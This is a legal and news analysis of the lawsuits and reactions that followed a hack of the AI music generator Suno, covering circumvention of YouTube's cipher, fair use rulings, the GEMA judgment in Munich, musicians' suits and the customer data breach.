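He also left open whether yt-dlp and its predecessor, youtube-dl, use a key that YouTube itself issues, bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between. This question looks like Suno's better chance. The code of yt-dlp is public, and the program can take the script that YouTube sends to web browsers and run the same calculation to find the file's address. In 2020, after the RIAA got GitHub to remove youtube-dl, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the program contained no secret key and did only what a browser does.

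If Saylor accepts that description, yt-dlp looks like the borrowed password. The labels can answer that YouTube sends the script only for its own player, just as the studios supply keys only for licensed DVD players. But YouTube sends its script to anyone who opens the page, while a manufacturer has to sign a licence to get a DVD key, so the DVD cases do not fully settle the point.

### Other courts on YouTube's cipher

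Several other judges have let similar claims proceed. In February 2026, in a dispute between two YouTube creators, a magistrate judge in California found that the cipher qualifies as an access control even though the public can watch the videos freely, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*. A New York judge let a proposed class action over YouTube scraping proceed against the video company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. Saylor relied on his order in the labels' case two days later, when he let a similar claim proceed in country musician Tony Justice's proposed class action against Suno.

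These rulings suggest that judges do not think free viewing automatically defeats the claim. But they all came before the parties had tested the technology with evidence, so they support the labels less than one might expect from their number.

An appeals court may soon give a firmer answer. In 2020, the stream-ripping site Yout sued the RIAA, asking a court to declare its service legal. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) recounts that a Connecticut judge ruled against Yout in 2022 because it had failed to show that it did not circumvent YouTube's protection. Yout appealed. Suno and Udio later sought to intervene, and Yout told the court that their criticism of the 2022 ruling was "precisely right", according to Complete Music Update's *Stream-ripper Yout says Suno and Udio have criticism "precisely right"* (2025).

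TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case* shows that the appeal was still undecided in the spring of 2026, and searches up to early December found no decision. A ruling would bind Hellerstein, whose court is in the same circuit as Connecticut, but not Saylor in Massachusetts, though he would probably pay close attention to it.

A Munich court has already ruled against Suno over the cipher, in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that Suno could not use the European exception for data mining, partly because it had circumvented the cipher to get songs from YouTube. The ruling is a poor guide to the American case because European law protects copy controls as well as access controls, so the distinction Suno relies on in Massachusetts would not have saved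 it in Munich. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* also notes that much of the factual background, including the stream ripping, was undisputed in Munich.

### Would a fair use win end the circumvention claim?

The labels say that bypassing a technical lock is illegal even without a link to copyright infringement. American courts are divided, with some requiring that link and others treating the bypass as illegal in itself. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge in that case declined to choose between these views because Reddit's claim met the stricter one.

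The stricter view could help Suno greatly. If its training was fair use, Suno could argue that it bypassed the cipher only to make lawful copies, so the circumvention wasn't linked to any infringement. Saylor and Hellerstein both let the claims proceed without ruling on this.

Suno also argues that the labels have no right to bring the circumvention claim. The law lets a "person injured" by circumvention sue, and in its September answer Suno denied that the labels fit that description. The cipher belongs to YouTube, and Suno can argue that any harm to the labels came from the copying. But the law defines circumvention as bypassing a lock without the copyright owner's authority, and the labels say they own the copyrights, so it is hard to treat them as outsiders to the claim.

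### The Anthropic books case

The labels have another reason to care about where the recordings came from. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, who also wrote the rulings on X and Bright Data, held that training its AI models on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover keeping the pirated books in a permanent central library, and he was ready to send that claim to trial. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

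Alsup treated the training and the pirated library as separate uses, so Complete Music Update slightly overstates the ruling when it says training is allowed only if a company starts with legitimately obtained copies. But he strongly doubted that a company could excuse downloading from a pirate site by pointing to a later lawful use.

Suno's case differs from one about pirated books because the labels themselves put many of their recordings on YouTube, while pirate libraries had no right to offer the books. Since Suno's source was legitimate, the labels have to show that it took the songs by an illegitimate method. The dispute over the cipher therefore matters to the fair use argument too, because the comparison with pirated books is much weaker if the ripping was legal.

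The labels' case would also be stronger if they could show that Suno kept recordings for purposes other than training. Suno still had the audio in 2025, when the labels' experts examined it. But a company facing a lawsuit has to preserve evidence, so this does not show that Suno was keeping a general music library.

Another judge in the same California court, Vince Chhabria, gave piracy less weight. Also in June 2025, he ruled that Meta's use of 13 authors' books to train its AI was fair use, even though Meta had taken the books from pirate libraries. He considered the downloading in light of its final purpose, training. But he wrote that AI companies would often lose if authors could prove that machine-made works were flooding the market for human ones. The labels make that argument against Suno. According to PayAuthors, Suno told Saylor on 30 October that the first suit may decide whether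 the argument holds.

Meta is still in court over its piracy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California has let the authors add a claim that Meta contributed to infringement by others (*Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*). Meta used file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a book to other people while downloading it. Programs like yt-dlp only download, so scraping YouTube does not expose Suno to the same accusation.

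No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling before the settlement, and neither his decision nor Chhabria's binds Saylor. The labels can cite Alsup's to argue that a bad source matters, and Suno can cite Chhabria's to argue that it matters much less than what a company does with the copies.

### What the leaked code adds as evidence

By July 2026, the labels' experts had been able to inspect Suno's source code for nearly seventeen months. The table compares what the labels had obtained through the lawsuit with what the leak made public.

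| Question in court | What the labels already had | What the leak added |
|---|---|---|
| Did Suno download from YouTube? | Suno's written answer of May 2025, which named the tools | File names and totals that agree with that answer |
| Which recordings did it copy? | Audio matches to millions of recordings, with artists and titles | Hours and clip counts, with no published list of titles |
| Did it bypass a lock? | Access to the code, and a chance to question Suno about it | Signs that Suno used proxies, but no published account of how it dealt with the cipher |
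| Did it respect paywalls? | Access to the code and the training data | The names of Deezer and Pond5, without the method |

Suno's admissions have made the leak even less useful as evidence of downloading. In its 20 October answer to the second suit, Suno again admitted using yt-dlp to obtain audio from YouTube for training data, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It denied that this was unlawful and did not accept the labels' account of what YouTube intended its technology to do. An admission in a formal answer helps the labels more than any leaked file, because Suno generally cannot dispute it later in the same case.

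The proxies are the most useful detail in the leak for the labels. They may help show that Suno knew YouTube would object, which the labels could use to argue that the infringement was deliberate. They do not prove that Suno bypassed the cipher, because proxies do not unscramble the address of a file. The labels probably did not need the leak to learn about the proxies, though, if the code that Suno showed them contained the same instructions.

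The leak could matter more if the hacker's files included something that Suno had failed to hand over. The labels could then ask Saylor to order more disclosure or to penalise Suno. Nothing public suggests that the files did, and the confidentiality rules would make it hard for an outsider to know.

### Can the labels use hacked files in court?

The labels can probably use the leaked documents as evidence if they had no part in the theft. The American rule against illegally obtained evidence mainly applies to the police and other public officials. In a civil case, a judge can usually admit a stolen document if it is relevant and genuine.

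Judges can still refuse to let plaintiffs use leaked material. In 2016, a federal judge in Missouri barred customers who were suing the dating site Ashley Madison from using internal documents that hackers had put online. The company said some were confidential communications with its lawyers. Source code is less likely to raise that concern, but a judge might be just as unwilling to let a hack replace the court's own process for exchanging documents.

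The labels would also have to show that the files came from Suno. Suno has made this easier by describing them as its own outdated source code. Comments that Suno's engineers wrote in the code as part of their work would generally count as the company's own statements, so the usual ban on second-hand evidence would not apply to them. The labels could not simply submit 404 Media's article as proof of what the code contained, because it is a journalist's account of the files.

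Universal and Sony can avoid most of these problems by using the versions they received from Suno. That may be another reason they left the leak out of their amended complaint.

### Does it matter that the code is old?

Suno says it no longer uses the leaked code, but this is a poor defence to the labels' main claims. Copyright infringement happens when someone makes the copy, and the labels are suing over copies that Suno made to train its earlier models. Code from 2023 and 2024 is therefore more relevant than the code Suno uses now.

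If the leaked files show that Suno downloaded particular recordings before September 2023, those dates could help Suno argue that the labels filed the second suit too late.

The age of the code matters more to the dispute over v6. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' claim that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music. The hacker took the files about ten months before Suno released v6, so they may show what went into the older models, but they cannot show how much of it Suno passed on to the new ones.

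### Who else could use the leak?

The leak is more useful to people who, unlike Universal and Sony, have not been able to look inside Suno. The two labels cannot freely share what their experts saw, so a podcaster, or a composer who sells music through Pond5, would have had little public evidence about Suno's scraping before July 2026.

A musician can start a lawsuit against Suno with enough facts to make the claim plausible, even without proof, and press reports can help supply those facts. Music Business Worldwide notes that an earlier 404 Media article about Nvidia's scraping of YouTube led to a class action in 2025. The musician would still have to show that Suno copied a particular song, and the published totals do not identify any songs. To find out, the musician would need the kind of access to Suno's training data that the labels got only after suing.

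## How did artists and their organisations respond?

No musician, musicians' union or songwriters' body is known to have issued a statement about the leak. One music site attributed a reaction to the producer Kenneth Blume, formerly known as Kenny Beats, but the words appear to come from another musician, who posted them weeks earlier. Searches may have missed comments on social media.

Before the July leak, artists' representatives had published an open letter against Suno in February 2026, and several musicians had accused AI companies of theft in June after finding their songs in training datasets. After the leak, the German collecting society GEMA won a case it had filed in January 2025, and the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell sued Suno in September. There is no known link between Isbell's suit and the leak.

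### The quote about 22 songs

In *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube*, published the day after the leak, the Irish site Nialler9 quoted Blume as asking people who thought his music sounded like AI whether Suno had used "a dataset that contained 22 of my songs".

The same sentence had appeared in June in Interspace Music's *21 Million Copyrighted Songs Found in AI Training Datasets*, so it can't be a reaction to the July leak. That article credits it to the electronic act DJ Sabrina the Teenage DJ, posting on the social network Bluesky. This attribution is probably right, because the article says where the post appeared, and Ground News' *SZA slams AI music use after discovering 238 of her songs* also lists DJ Sabrina among the musicians who found their work in the datasets. Interspace Music printed a quote from Blume directly above DJ Sabrina's, which may be how the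 two got mixed up.

Blume attacked Suno in a post on X on 21 June. Ross (2026), in *Artists can now check whether their music has been used*, quotes him calling the company's staff "true losers" who were "stealing from countless struggling musicians". The published quotes from his post do not include a number of songs.

### What The Atlantic's databases show

Blume and DJ Sabrina were responding to an investigation by The Atlantic's Alex Reisner. In June 2026 he reported that AI developers were sharing four music datasets, and the magazine released a tool, AI Watchdog, that lets anyone search them by artist. One dataset has about 12 million tracks, another about 9 million, and the other two just over 100,000 each, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*. Each has been downloaded several thousand times.

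The singer SZA made the best-known complaint. "Jus checked and music AI has trained off 238 of my songs," she wrote on Instagram, adding that she was certain some were unreleased. *SZA and Kenneth Blume Speak Against Their Songs Being Used for AI* (Schwartz, 2026) also quotes a second post, in which she argued that AI companies take disproportionately from Black artists, who have little legal protection. In that post, she claimed that the DJ and producer Diplo owned part of Suno and was trying to train it on Black writers and producers. According to AI Musicpreneur, Diplo replied that he was "definitely not" an investor.

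Some musicians took The Atlantic's searchable database for a list of the music Suno had used. One wrote on X that The Atlantic had published "the music used by suno and udio" and that the companies had used 138 of her songs, nearly her whole catalogue. Backlist's *The Atlantic’s searchable Suno and Udio training-data database* (2026) reproduces her post.

Finding a song with the tool does not prove that anyone trained on it, because developers may leave out some of the works in a dataset, according to a note beside the tool. Some datasets also hold several copies of the same work, so SZA's 238 entries may represent fewer songs. Reisner found that Google and Stability AI, which makes image and audio generators, had used tracks from one of the smaller datasets, the Free Music Archive. It is not publicly known who used most of the other datasets.

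There are also reasons to doubt that Suno relied on these datasets. The largest, LAION-DISCO-12M, came out in November 2024, three months after Suno told the court that it had already trained on tens of millions of recordings. The dataset contains only links to YouTube tracks and descriptions of them, so a developer would still have to download the audio. None of the nine labels in the leaked code refers to LAION or the Free Music Archive. Suno could have used either later, or under another name, but the leak provides no evidence that it did.

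Most of the musicians who complained were probably still right that Suno had copied their songs. Suno has said it collected nearly all the music of reasonable quality on the open internet. That admission is better evidence than a search result from AI Watchdog, at least for songs online by 2024.

The tool may also help explain why individual artists protested in June and not in July. It gave each musician a personal number to post, while the published details of the leak listed hours of audio but no titles to search. Reporters covering the leak used older comments instead. Paste Magazine's *Suno hack reveals millions of songs from YouTube, Genius, and Deezer* repeated what SZA and Blume had said in June, and MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* quoted the February letter at length.

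### The Say No To Suno letter

The letter appeared on 23 February 2026 on the blog Music Technology Policy, as Music Business Worldwide reported. Its signatories included:

- Ron Gubitz, executive director of the Music Artist Coalition
- Helienne Lindvall, president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance
- Chris Castle of the Artist Rights Institute
- David Lowery, a musician who edits the artists' rights blog The Trichordist
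- Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter on the board of the Artist Rights Alliance
- Blake Morgan, a producer and president of the label ECR Music Group

They called Suno a "smash and grab" business and compared it to the thieves who robbed the Louvre in October 2025. Their main complaints were that Suno had scraped the world's music without permission and was now competing with the musicians it had taken from. They said Suno was "putting artists in the service of their technology" and warned artists against using the product, because any music they put into it could become material for endless imitations with little or no payment.

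In *Say No to Suno*, Gubitz, Lindvall and colleagues (2026) say they welcome innovation, but ask for stronger legal and technical safeguards for artists' work and for the music community to reject Suno. The letter came three months after Warner became the first major label to license music to the company, so the signatories also needed to persuade labels.

Three days later, Merritt made the case more personally in an interview carried by WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station. She said AI music companies had built their business on musicians' property "without transparency, consent, or payment", while clearly valuing their own property. Suno later asked the judge to keep the size of its training set secret, which gives her argument some support. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, answered in the WBUR report that technology often moves faster than the law and that Suno tries not to break it.

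The leak supported the signatories' charge of scraping with names and figures, but the campaign is not known to have commented on it. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who organised the 2024 petition on AI training that Deezer signed, is not known to have commented either. He calls unlicensed training theft in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Music is Everywhere. Is it Legal?*, a discussion from when AI songs made up only 18 percent of uploads to Deezer.

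### Musicians who use or defend AI

Other musicians defend AI tools, and some use Suno openly. Diplo replied to SZA that "the villain isn't the tech". The producer Timbaland said AI offered creators "more creativity", though he has a business interest, having become an adviser to Suno in 2024.

Three weeks after the leak, a guest writer described a more private use of AI in Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026). The writer had filled a notebook with lyrics over three decades and used AI to turn them into finished songs. Without AI, a lyricist who cannot sing or hire a band may never have their songs heard.

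The musician 1010Benja has refused to apologise for making "Semiramis' Dream" with Suno. AInauten's *I hate that I don’t hate this song made with Suno* summarises a review by a critic who finds most of Suno's output "offensively boring" but admits to enjoying this track.

These musicians defend what people can make with AI, but none of them is known to have defended how Suno collected its recordings. A musician could easily like the product and still think the company should have paid for its training data. The campaigners' argument that AI songs compete with human ones is harder to reconcile with using Suno, because it would apply even if Suno had licensed every recording.

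### Musicians' lawsuits against Suno

The Atlantic counted at least 12 lawsuits against Suno and its rival Udio as of June 2026. Several came from independent musicians, who have much less money for lawyers than the labels but often own both the song and the recording.

MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) reports that in August, Judge Saylor dismissed a claim under Tennessee's consumer protection law in one of these cases but let federal copyright claims proceed, including one over circumvention. The case appears to be the proposed class action by the country musician Tony Justice, since the date, the judge and the Tennessee claim all match.

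Suno had argued that the musicians needed to identify Suno songs that were substantially similar to theirs. Saylor replied that there was "no categorical requirement that a plaintiff must produce the derivative work" at that stage. This helps musicians who suspect that Suno is imitating them but have no practical way to search the millions of tracks its users make every day. They will still need to find similar songs to win that claim.

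The ruling also means that the Justice case covers a claim Universal and Sony do not currently make, that Suno's songs themselves infringe copyright. One reason may be that the two companies are suing over recordings, and copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from imitating its sound. Copyright in a composition is broader. A new recording that reuses a protected melody can infringe it even if every note is newly performed, so musicians who own their compositions have a stronger basis for complaining about Suno's output.

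The instrumental duo The American Dollar sued Suno in May 2026, saying that their revenue from licensing music had fallen by nearly 80 percent since Suno's first version became available. Their claim is relevant to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Judge Chhabria said authors suing Meta had failed to produce enough evidence on that factor. To prove that Suno caused the fall in their income, the duo would have to rule out other causes, such as competing AI generators or a general decline in prices for background music.

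A study for CISAC, the international body for collecting societies, forecast that generative AI could put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, with losses totalling €10 billion over five years. CISAC's members collect that revenue and want AI companies to buy licences, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The study is also a forecast, and courts will want evidence of losses that have already happened.

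### Jason Isbell and the right to an identity

Jason Isbell, a Grammy-winning singer-songwriter from Alabama, and several other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts in September 2026. They accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify musicians. They compare it to the Borg, the Star Trek aliens who absorb individuals into a collective and erase their identities (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*).

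The theory would protect a singer's voice against imitation, which copyright in a recording does not. If Suno produces a new song in a voice very like Isbell's, it may not have reused any sound from his records. But many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness and sometimes voice. In 1988 a federal appeals court applied California law to let Bette Midler sue Ford, which had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a car advertisement. Ford had permission to use the song, but the court held that this did not entitle it to imitate her distinctive voice commercially.

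An identity claim could be especially useful to artists whose labels own their recordings. They usually cannot sue over the copying of those recordings, but they may still have rights in their own voices. Isbell can also point to Suno's agreement with Warner, which lets Warner's artists decide whether users can generate songs with their voices, and argue that musicians without such an agreement should have the same choice.

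Suno's block on artist names weakens the comparison with Midler. Ford set out to imitate one famous singer, while Suno tells users to make original music and tries to stop them from requesting particular artists. The musicians would need to show that the model reproduces something that identifies them individually, not just a singing style that many country or soul performers share. They could answer that listeners can recognise a voice even if nobody typed the singer's name.

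Suno can also argue that federal copyright law overrides the state claims, as it can override some claims over a website's terms. Courts have accepted this argument when a publicity claim was really an objection to the use of a copyrighted recording. Isbell's claim is more likely to survive this argument if it concerns new songs in a recognisable voice than if it concerns only the copies made for training.

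Such a claim may also be hard to bring as a class action, because the main questions need to be common to everyone in the class. A court that decides whether one Suno song sounds like Isbell learns little about whether another song sounds like someone else. The musicians would do better to focus on the training process, which Suno presumably applied to all of them in the same way.

### The musicians' union against the labels

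The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, sued Universal and Warner in early June 2026. The union alleges that the labels licensed recordings featuring its members to Suno and Udio without the members' consent and kept the money. Of the two, only Warner is known to have licensed music to Suno, so the claim against Universal presumably concerns its agreement with Udio.

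A session player is in a weak position to sue an AI company directly because the label usually owns the recording. As the owner, the label decides whether to sue, settle or sell a licence, and it receives the payment. Any money the player gets depends on contracts with the label. Tech Times points out that musicians have no automatic share in what an AI company pays a label to settle.

In mid-July, Warner asked the court to dismiss the union's case, according to Ross (2026) in *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer*. No decision has been reported.

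A coalition of artists' groups led by the European Music Managers Alliance made a similar complaint about consent in an open letter to labels and publishers on 22 June. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) reports that some artists and songwriters had received letters telling them that AI licences already covered their work. The outlet counts 29 organisations behind the open letter, while AXS TV counts 31.

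The signatories include the Music Artists Coalition and the Artist Rights Alliance, whose representatives had also signed the February letter against Suno. They therefore objected both to Suno's training without permission and to labels giving that permission without asking the artists. If Suno paid Universal and Sony for a licence, the two labels would get much of what they want, but this would solve only part of the problem for the artists' groups, because artists could still have no say and receive little of the money.

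### GEMA v. Suno

On 31 July 2026, sixteen days after the leak, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno. The ruling did not depend on the hacked code, because Suno had not disputed in the case that it trained on the songs or took them from YouTube.

GEMA sued over six compositions: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German hit for Helene Fischer; Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young"; Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin"; and the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". It did not rely on any rights in the recordings.

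To show that Suno's model could reproduce the songs, GEMA prompted versions 3.5 and 4 with each song's title, lyrics and musical style. According to Simmons & Simmons, it repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and submitted the most strikingly similar results. The lyrics in those results proved little because GEMA had supplied them, but the melodies are much better evidence, since the prompts didn't specify any notes.

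The court's first finding was about whether the model can produce a copy at all. Picking the closest matches from as many as 176 attempts is a reasonable way to test that, though it would be a poor way to measure how often customers get a copy.

The judges found that the model had memorised the songs, while Suno said its system had only learned patterns. They held that a model legally contains a copy of a song if it can reproduce the song recognisably, even though the song exists inside it only as probabilities. They considered it enough that people could perceive the work indirectly, by using the generator. A CD is roughly similar, because nobody can hear the music on it without a player. But unlike a CD player, which plays the same song every time, Suno's model gave GEMA many different results.

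Because Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, the judges found that it had made infringing copies there. They also found that the generated songs infringed, and that offering them through Suno's service made the works available to the public. Suno's other defences all failed.

| Suno's defence | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The European exception for data mining covers the copying | The exception allows copying for analysis, and copies inside a finished model do not serve that purpose |
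| GEMA wrote the prompts, so GEMA was responsible for the results | The prompts were simple and open-ended, and the similarities came from Suno's training data and design |
| Suno is a neutral host for its users' material | Suno plays an active part in generating the songs |
| The copies were only temporary | They had economic value of their own |
| Suno complies with the EU's AI Act | Complying with the AI Act does not replace a copyright licence |

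The six songs are very famous, which may limit what the result shows about Suno's other training data. A model is more likely to memorise a song that occurs many times in its training data, as hits do through live versions, covers and re-uploads. An obscure song that Suno downloaded once may have left no recognisable copy. In the court's view, GEMA proved that Suno's claim to store no songs was wrong for these six, but it did not prove that the model contains every song it was trained on.

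Suno says it now stops users from entering lyrics that match existing works, so its filters might block some of GEMA's prompts. That would not refute the finding about memorisation, because filtering prompts does not change the model.

More unusually, the German judges ruled on American law, because Suno had trained the model in the United States. They decided that all four fair use factors favoured the composers. They considered the case different from those in which courts had ruled for Anthropic and Meta, because Suno's outputs were substantially similar to the original works and could replace them in the market. In those two cases, the authors had not shown that the AI systems gave users infringing copies of their books.

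Judge Saylor does not have to follow a German court's view of American law. GEMA's evidence also doesn't fit the labels' case well, because it proved similarity to compositions and the labels own recordings. It is more relevant to songwriters suing in the United States, who could run the same kind of test on their own melodies.

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training, keeping copies of them in its model, and offering them to the public through its service. The order also covers training in the United States, but it may be difficult to enforce there because American courts are much more willing to enforce foreign awards of money than foreign orders about a company's conduct. German courts can fine a company that disobeys them, so the order matters more if Suno wants to keep doing business in Germany.

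Suno must also disclose the extent of its infringement and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that the disclosure includes the revenue Suno earned from the infringement. That information could help GEMA negotiate a licence covering far more than six songs. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said after the ruling that AI companies must buy licences and may not use its members' works for free. A week before the judgment, GEMA had launched PLAI, a service that sells licensed datasets for AI training.

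Suno's v6 models, launched in September, replaced the versions GEMA tested. The ban on keeping the songs in a model therefore affects Suno's current product only if v6 can also reproduce them, and nobody is known to have tested that.

Other European courts may disagree about memorisation. The English High Court found, in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that an image generator did not contain copies of the pictures used to train it. Getty's appeal was due to be heard on 10 November 2026. In November 2025, GEMA won a similar case against OpenAI over song lyrics, but that ruling is also under appeal. Denmark's collecting society, Koda, is suing Suno as well.

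Suno said the Munich ruling rested on "a fundamental mischaracterization of how Suno's technology works" and that it was considering an appeal. The judgment was not final on 19 August. A losing party in Germany normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment, so the deadline has probably passed, but there is no known report of whether Suno appealed.

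## What did commentators, customers and regulators ask for?

Most commentators on the leak condemned Suno's scraping but didn't ask for anything specific. Two customers sued over the stolen account data, and one of them wants Suno to pay for at least ten years of credit monitoring. No regulator or legislator is known to have called for action over the leak, and a search for inquiries into Suno by state attorneys general or the US Senate found none.

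### Commentary on the scraping

Several outlets called the scraping theft or something close to it. David Nield wrote in TechRadar's *Suno trained its AI on millions of songs from YouTube Music, Deezer* that the hack had seemingly revealed how "egregious" the data theft was. The headline of Cyber Daily's *Suno data breach affecting 55m users* (2026) called the scraping illegal. The code is good evidence that Suno copied the songs, but no American court has yet decided whether that copying was fair use.

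*Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, also describes the scraping as a violation of intellectual property rights. An AI system wrote the entry, and according to a notice on the page, readers should not take it as the view of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

TechRadar said in its headline that critics called the scraping "staggering theft", but the phrase in the article comes from one anonymous Reddit user. Another Reddit user was unconcerned, saying that every language model had done the same. Neither comment is evidence of public opinion.

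Many journalists shared the second commenter's lack of surprise. In Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, Kris Holt wrote that AI companies' use of copyrighted music was "not exactly a secret" and pointed to The Atlantic's investigation a month earlier. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, had already defended the company on similar grounds, according to AI Musicpreneur, calling training on copyrighted music "stock standard" and something "every AI company does". Even if he is right, that doesn't make the practice lawful, and every company that copies music without permission may be liable.

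Other writers thought the leak mattered because it gave details. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* conceded that little of it was entirely new but said it showed "the machinery" behind Suno's general admission in court. 404 Media called the files a rare look at how companies build AI models. The detail is the best argument that the leak matters, because Suno's 2024 admission named no sources.

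### Is training a form of learning?

In 2024, Shulman compared Suno's model to a child learning from rock music, on the grounds that learning is not infringing. This is partly right, because a songwriter who has learned from a thousand records owes the copyright holders nothing for the influence.

The best reply is that a child can listen to the radio without copying anything, while Suno had to save the recordings before its model could learn from them. The US Copyright Office made this point about AI training in a May 2025 report. It wrote that a student could not copy every book in a library and claim fair use on the grounds of education, but would have to borrow or buy the books. The office also noted that people remember works imperfectly, while AI developers make perfect copies.

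Two federal judges in California have disagreed over the comparison. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup wrote that authors who complained about competition from AI-written books might as well complain about schools teaching children to write. Two days later, in the Meta case, Judge Chhabria called this a poor analogy because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works in almost no time. A remark by Suno investor C.C. Gong, of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, supports Chhabria's point. She wrote in February that she had "personally shifted most of my listening to Suno", in a post she later deleted, according to Futurism's *Slop Charts*. Gong is only one listener and has a financial interest in Suno, but her post is awkward for the company, which says its songs do not replace the recordings it trained on.

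Critics also doubt that Suno's model learns from songs without copying them. In 2024, the composer Ed Newton-Rex showed that Suno could easily produce near-clones of famous songs, according to MusicRadar's *It's awful, it's illegal, and it's bad for our society*. The software developer Willison listened to the labels' examples that year and concluded in *Listen to the AI-generated ripoff songs that got Udio and Suno sued* that fair use would not be easy to argue. The Munich court later found that Suno's model contained copies of six songs. In its earlier OpenAI ruling, the same chamber had treated works fixed in a model's parameters as copies, according to KI-Codex's *GEMA vs. the AI Titans (Suno.ai & OpenAI)*.

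### What customer data did the hacker take?

The hacker told 404 Media that they had accessed Suno's customer list as well as its code. The list had the email address or phone number that each customer used to sign up, along with payment details from Stripe, which processes Suno's card payments. 404 Media initially put the number of customers in the hundreds of thousands. It contacted people from a sample the hacker supplied, and some confirmed that they had signed up by phone and said Suno had never told them about a breach.

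The true number was far higher. Have I Been Pwned found more than 55 million email addresses in its copy of the data, about one for every two people who Suno says have used its product. Troy Hunt, who founded Have I Been Pwned, said that 24 percent of the addresses had appeared in earlier breaches, according to Teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users*. That leaves about 42 million addresses that were new to the service.

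Have I Been Pwned's *Suno Data Breach* (2026) describes tens of thousands of Stripe payment records with names, home addresses, purchase amounts, and each card's type, expiry date and last four digits. It does not list passwords among the stolen data.

CyberInsider's *Data breach at AI music service Suno exposed 55 million accounts* explains that the service checks datasets before adding them to the register, though a listing is not confirmation by the company. After TechCrunch reported the figure on 21 July, Suno spokesperson Rachel Racusen confirmed the November incident and did not dispute the number of people affected, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno’s data breach*.

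Suno disputes how serious the breach was. It says the hacker took no sensitive personal information, and that Suno cannot see customers' full card numbers in Stripe and does not collect bank details. This is consistent with the register's account of the payment records. But a fraudster who knows someone's address, recent purchase and last four card digits can write a convincing message pretending to be from Suno or a bank.

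### Did Suno have to tell its customers?

Suno decided that individual notices "were not warranted under applicable privacy laws" because of the "limited nature of the customer information believed to be involved". It was probably right about American law, but European law is harder for it to satisfy.

Each US state has its own notification law, which generally protects that state's residents wherever the company is based. Whether a company must notify people depends mainly on the type of data stolen, more than on the number of records, so a theft of 55 million email addresses may require no more notice than a theft of one. The National Association of Attorneys General lists Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers and card numbers with their security codes among the usual triggers. Some states also count an email address if the thief took its password too.

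| Where the customer lives | When Suno must notify customers | Email addresses and phone numbers | Partial card records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | A thief gets a name together with a Social Security number, official ID number, or financial account or card number | No | Probably not |
| California | A thief gets a name together with certain data, such as a card number and its required security code, or gets an email address and its password | No, if no passwords leaked | Probably not |
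| European Union | The breach is likely to create a high risk for the people affected | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case for notice |

Massachusetts is stricter than California about cards because it can require notice even if the thief did not get the security code. This applies only if the number would give access to the customer's account, which four digits would not.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, including an email address. It applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, as Suno does. The regulation requires a company to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company has to tell customers only if the risk is high.

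Suno would struggle to meet the exception to notifying regulators if the Stripe records included Europeans, since names, home addresses and purchase histories are useful for fraud. It is less clear whether Suno also had to notify customers. Its public explanation covers only individual notices. Suno may have told a European authority without this becoming known, since such reports are usually confidential. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suno was earning $300 million a year from subscriptions in February, and 2 percent of that is only $6 million, so the limit would be €10 million.

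Even where the law did not require notice, Suno could easily have emailed people and warned them to watch for fraudulent messages during the eight months before the news broke.

### The customers' lawsuits

Two customers, Frank Rugnetta and Alec Pilavian, filed proposed class actions in Massachusetts in July. Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno’s big data breach* (2026) lists their claims:

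- negligence
- breach of an implied contract to protect customers' data
- breach of the duty to act fairly under that contract
- unjust enrichment

None of these claims depends on the notification laws, because Suno could have been careless with the data even if it had no legal duty to disclose the leak.

Pilavian, who lives in Florida, sued on 24 July on behalf of everyone in the United States whose data the hacker took. He accuses Suno of using "cheap, ineffective security measures" and wants damages as well as the credit monitoring. Suno replied that the hacker had reached only "a limited amount of information associated with certain users". It also said it had hired an outside cybersecurity expert to audit its first findings, but is not known to have published the results.

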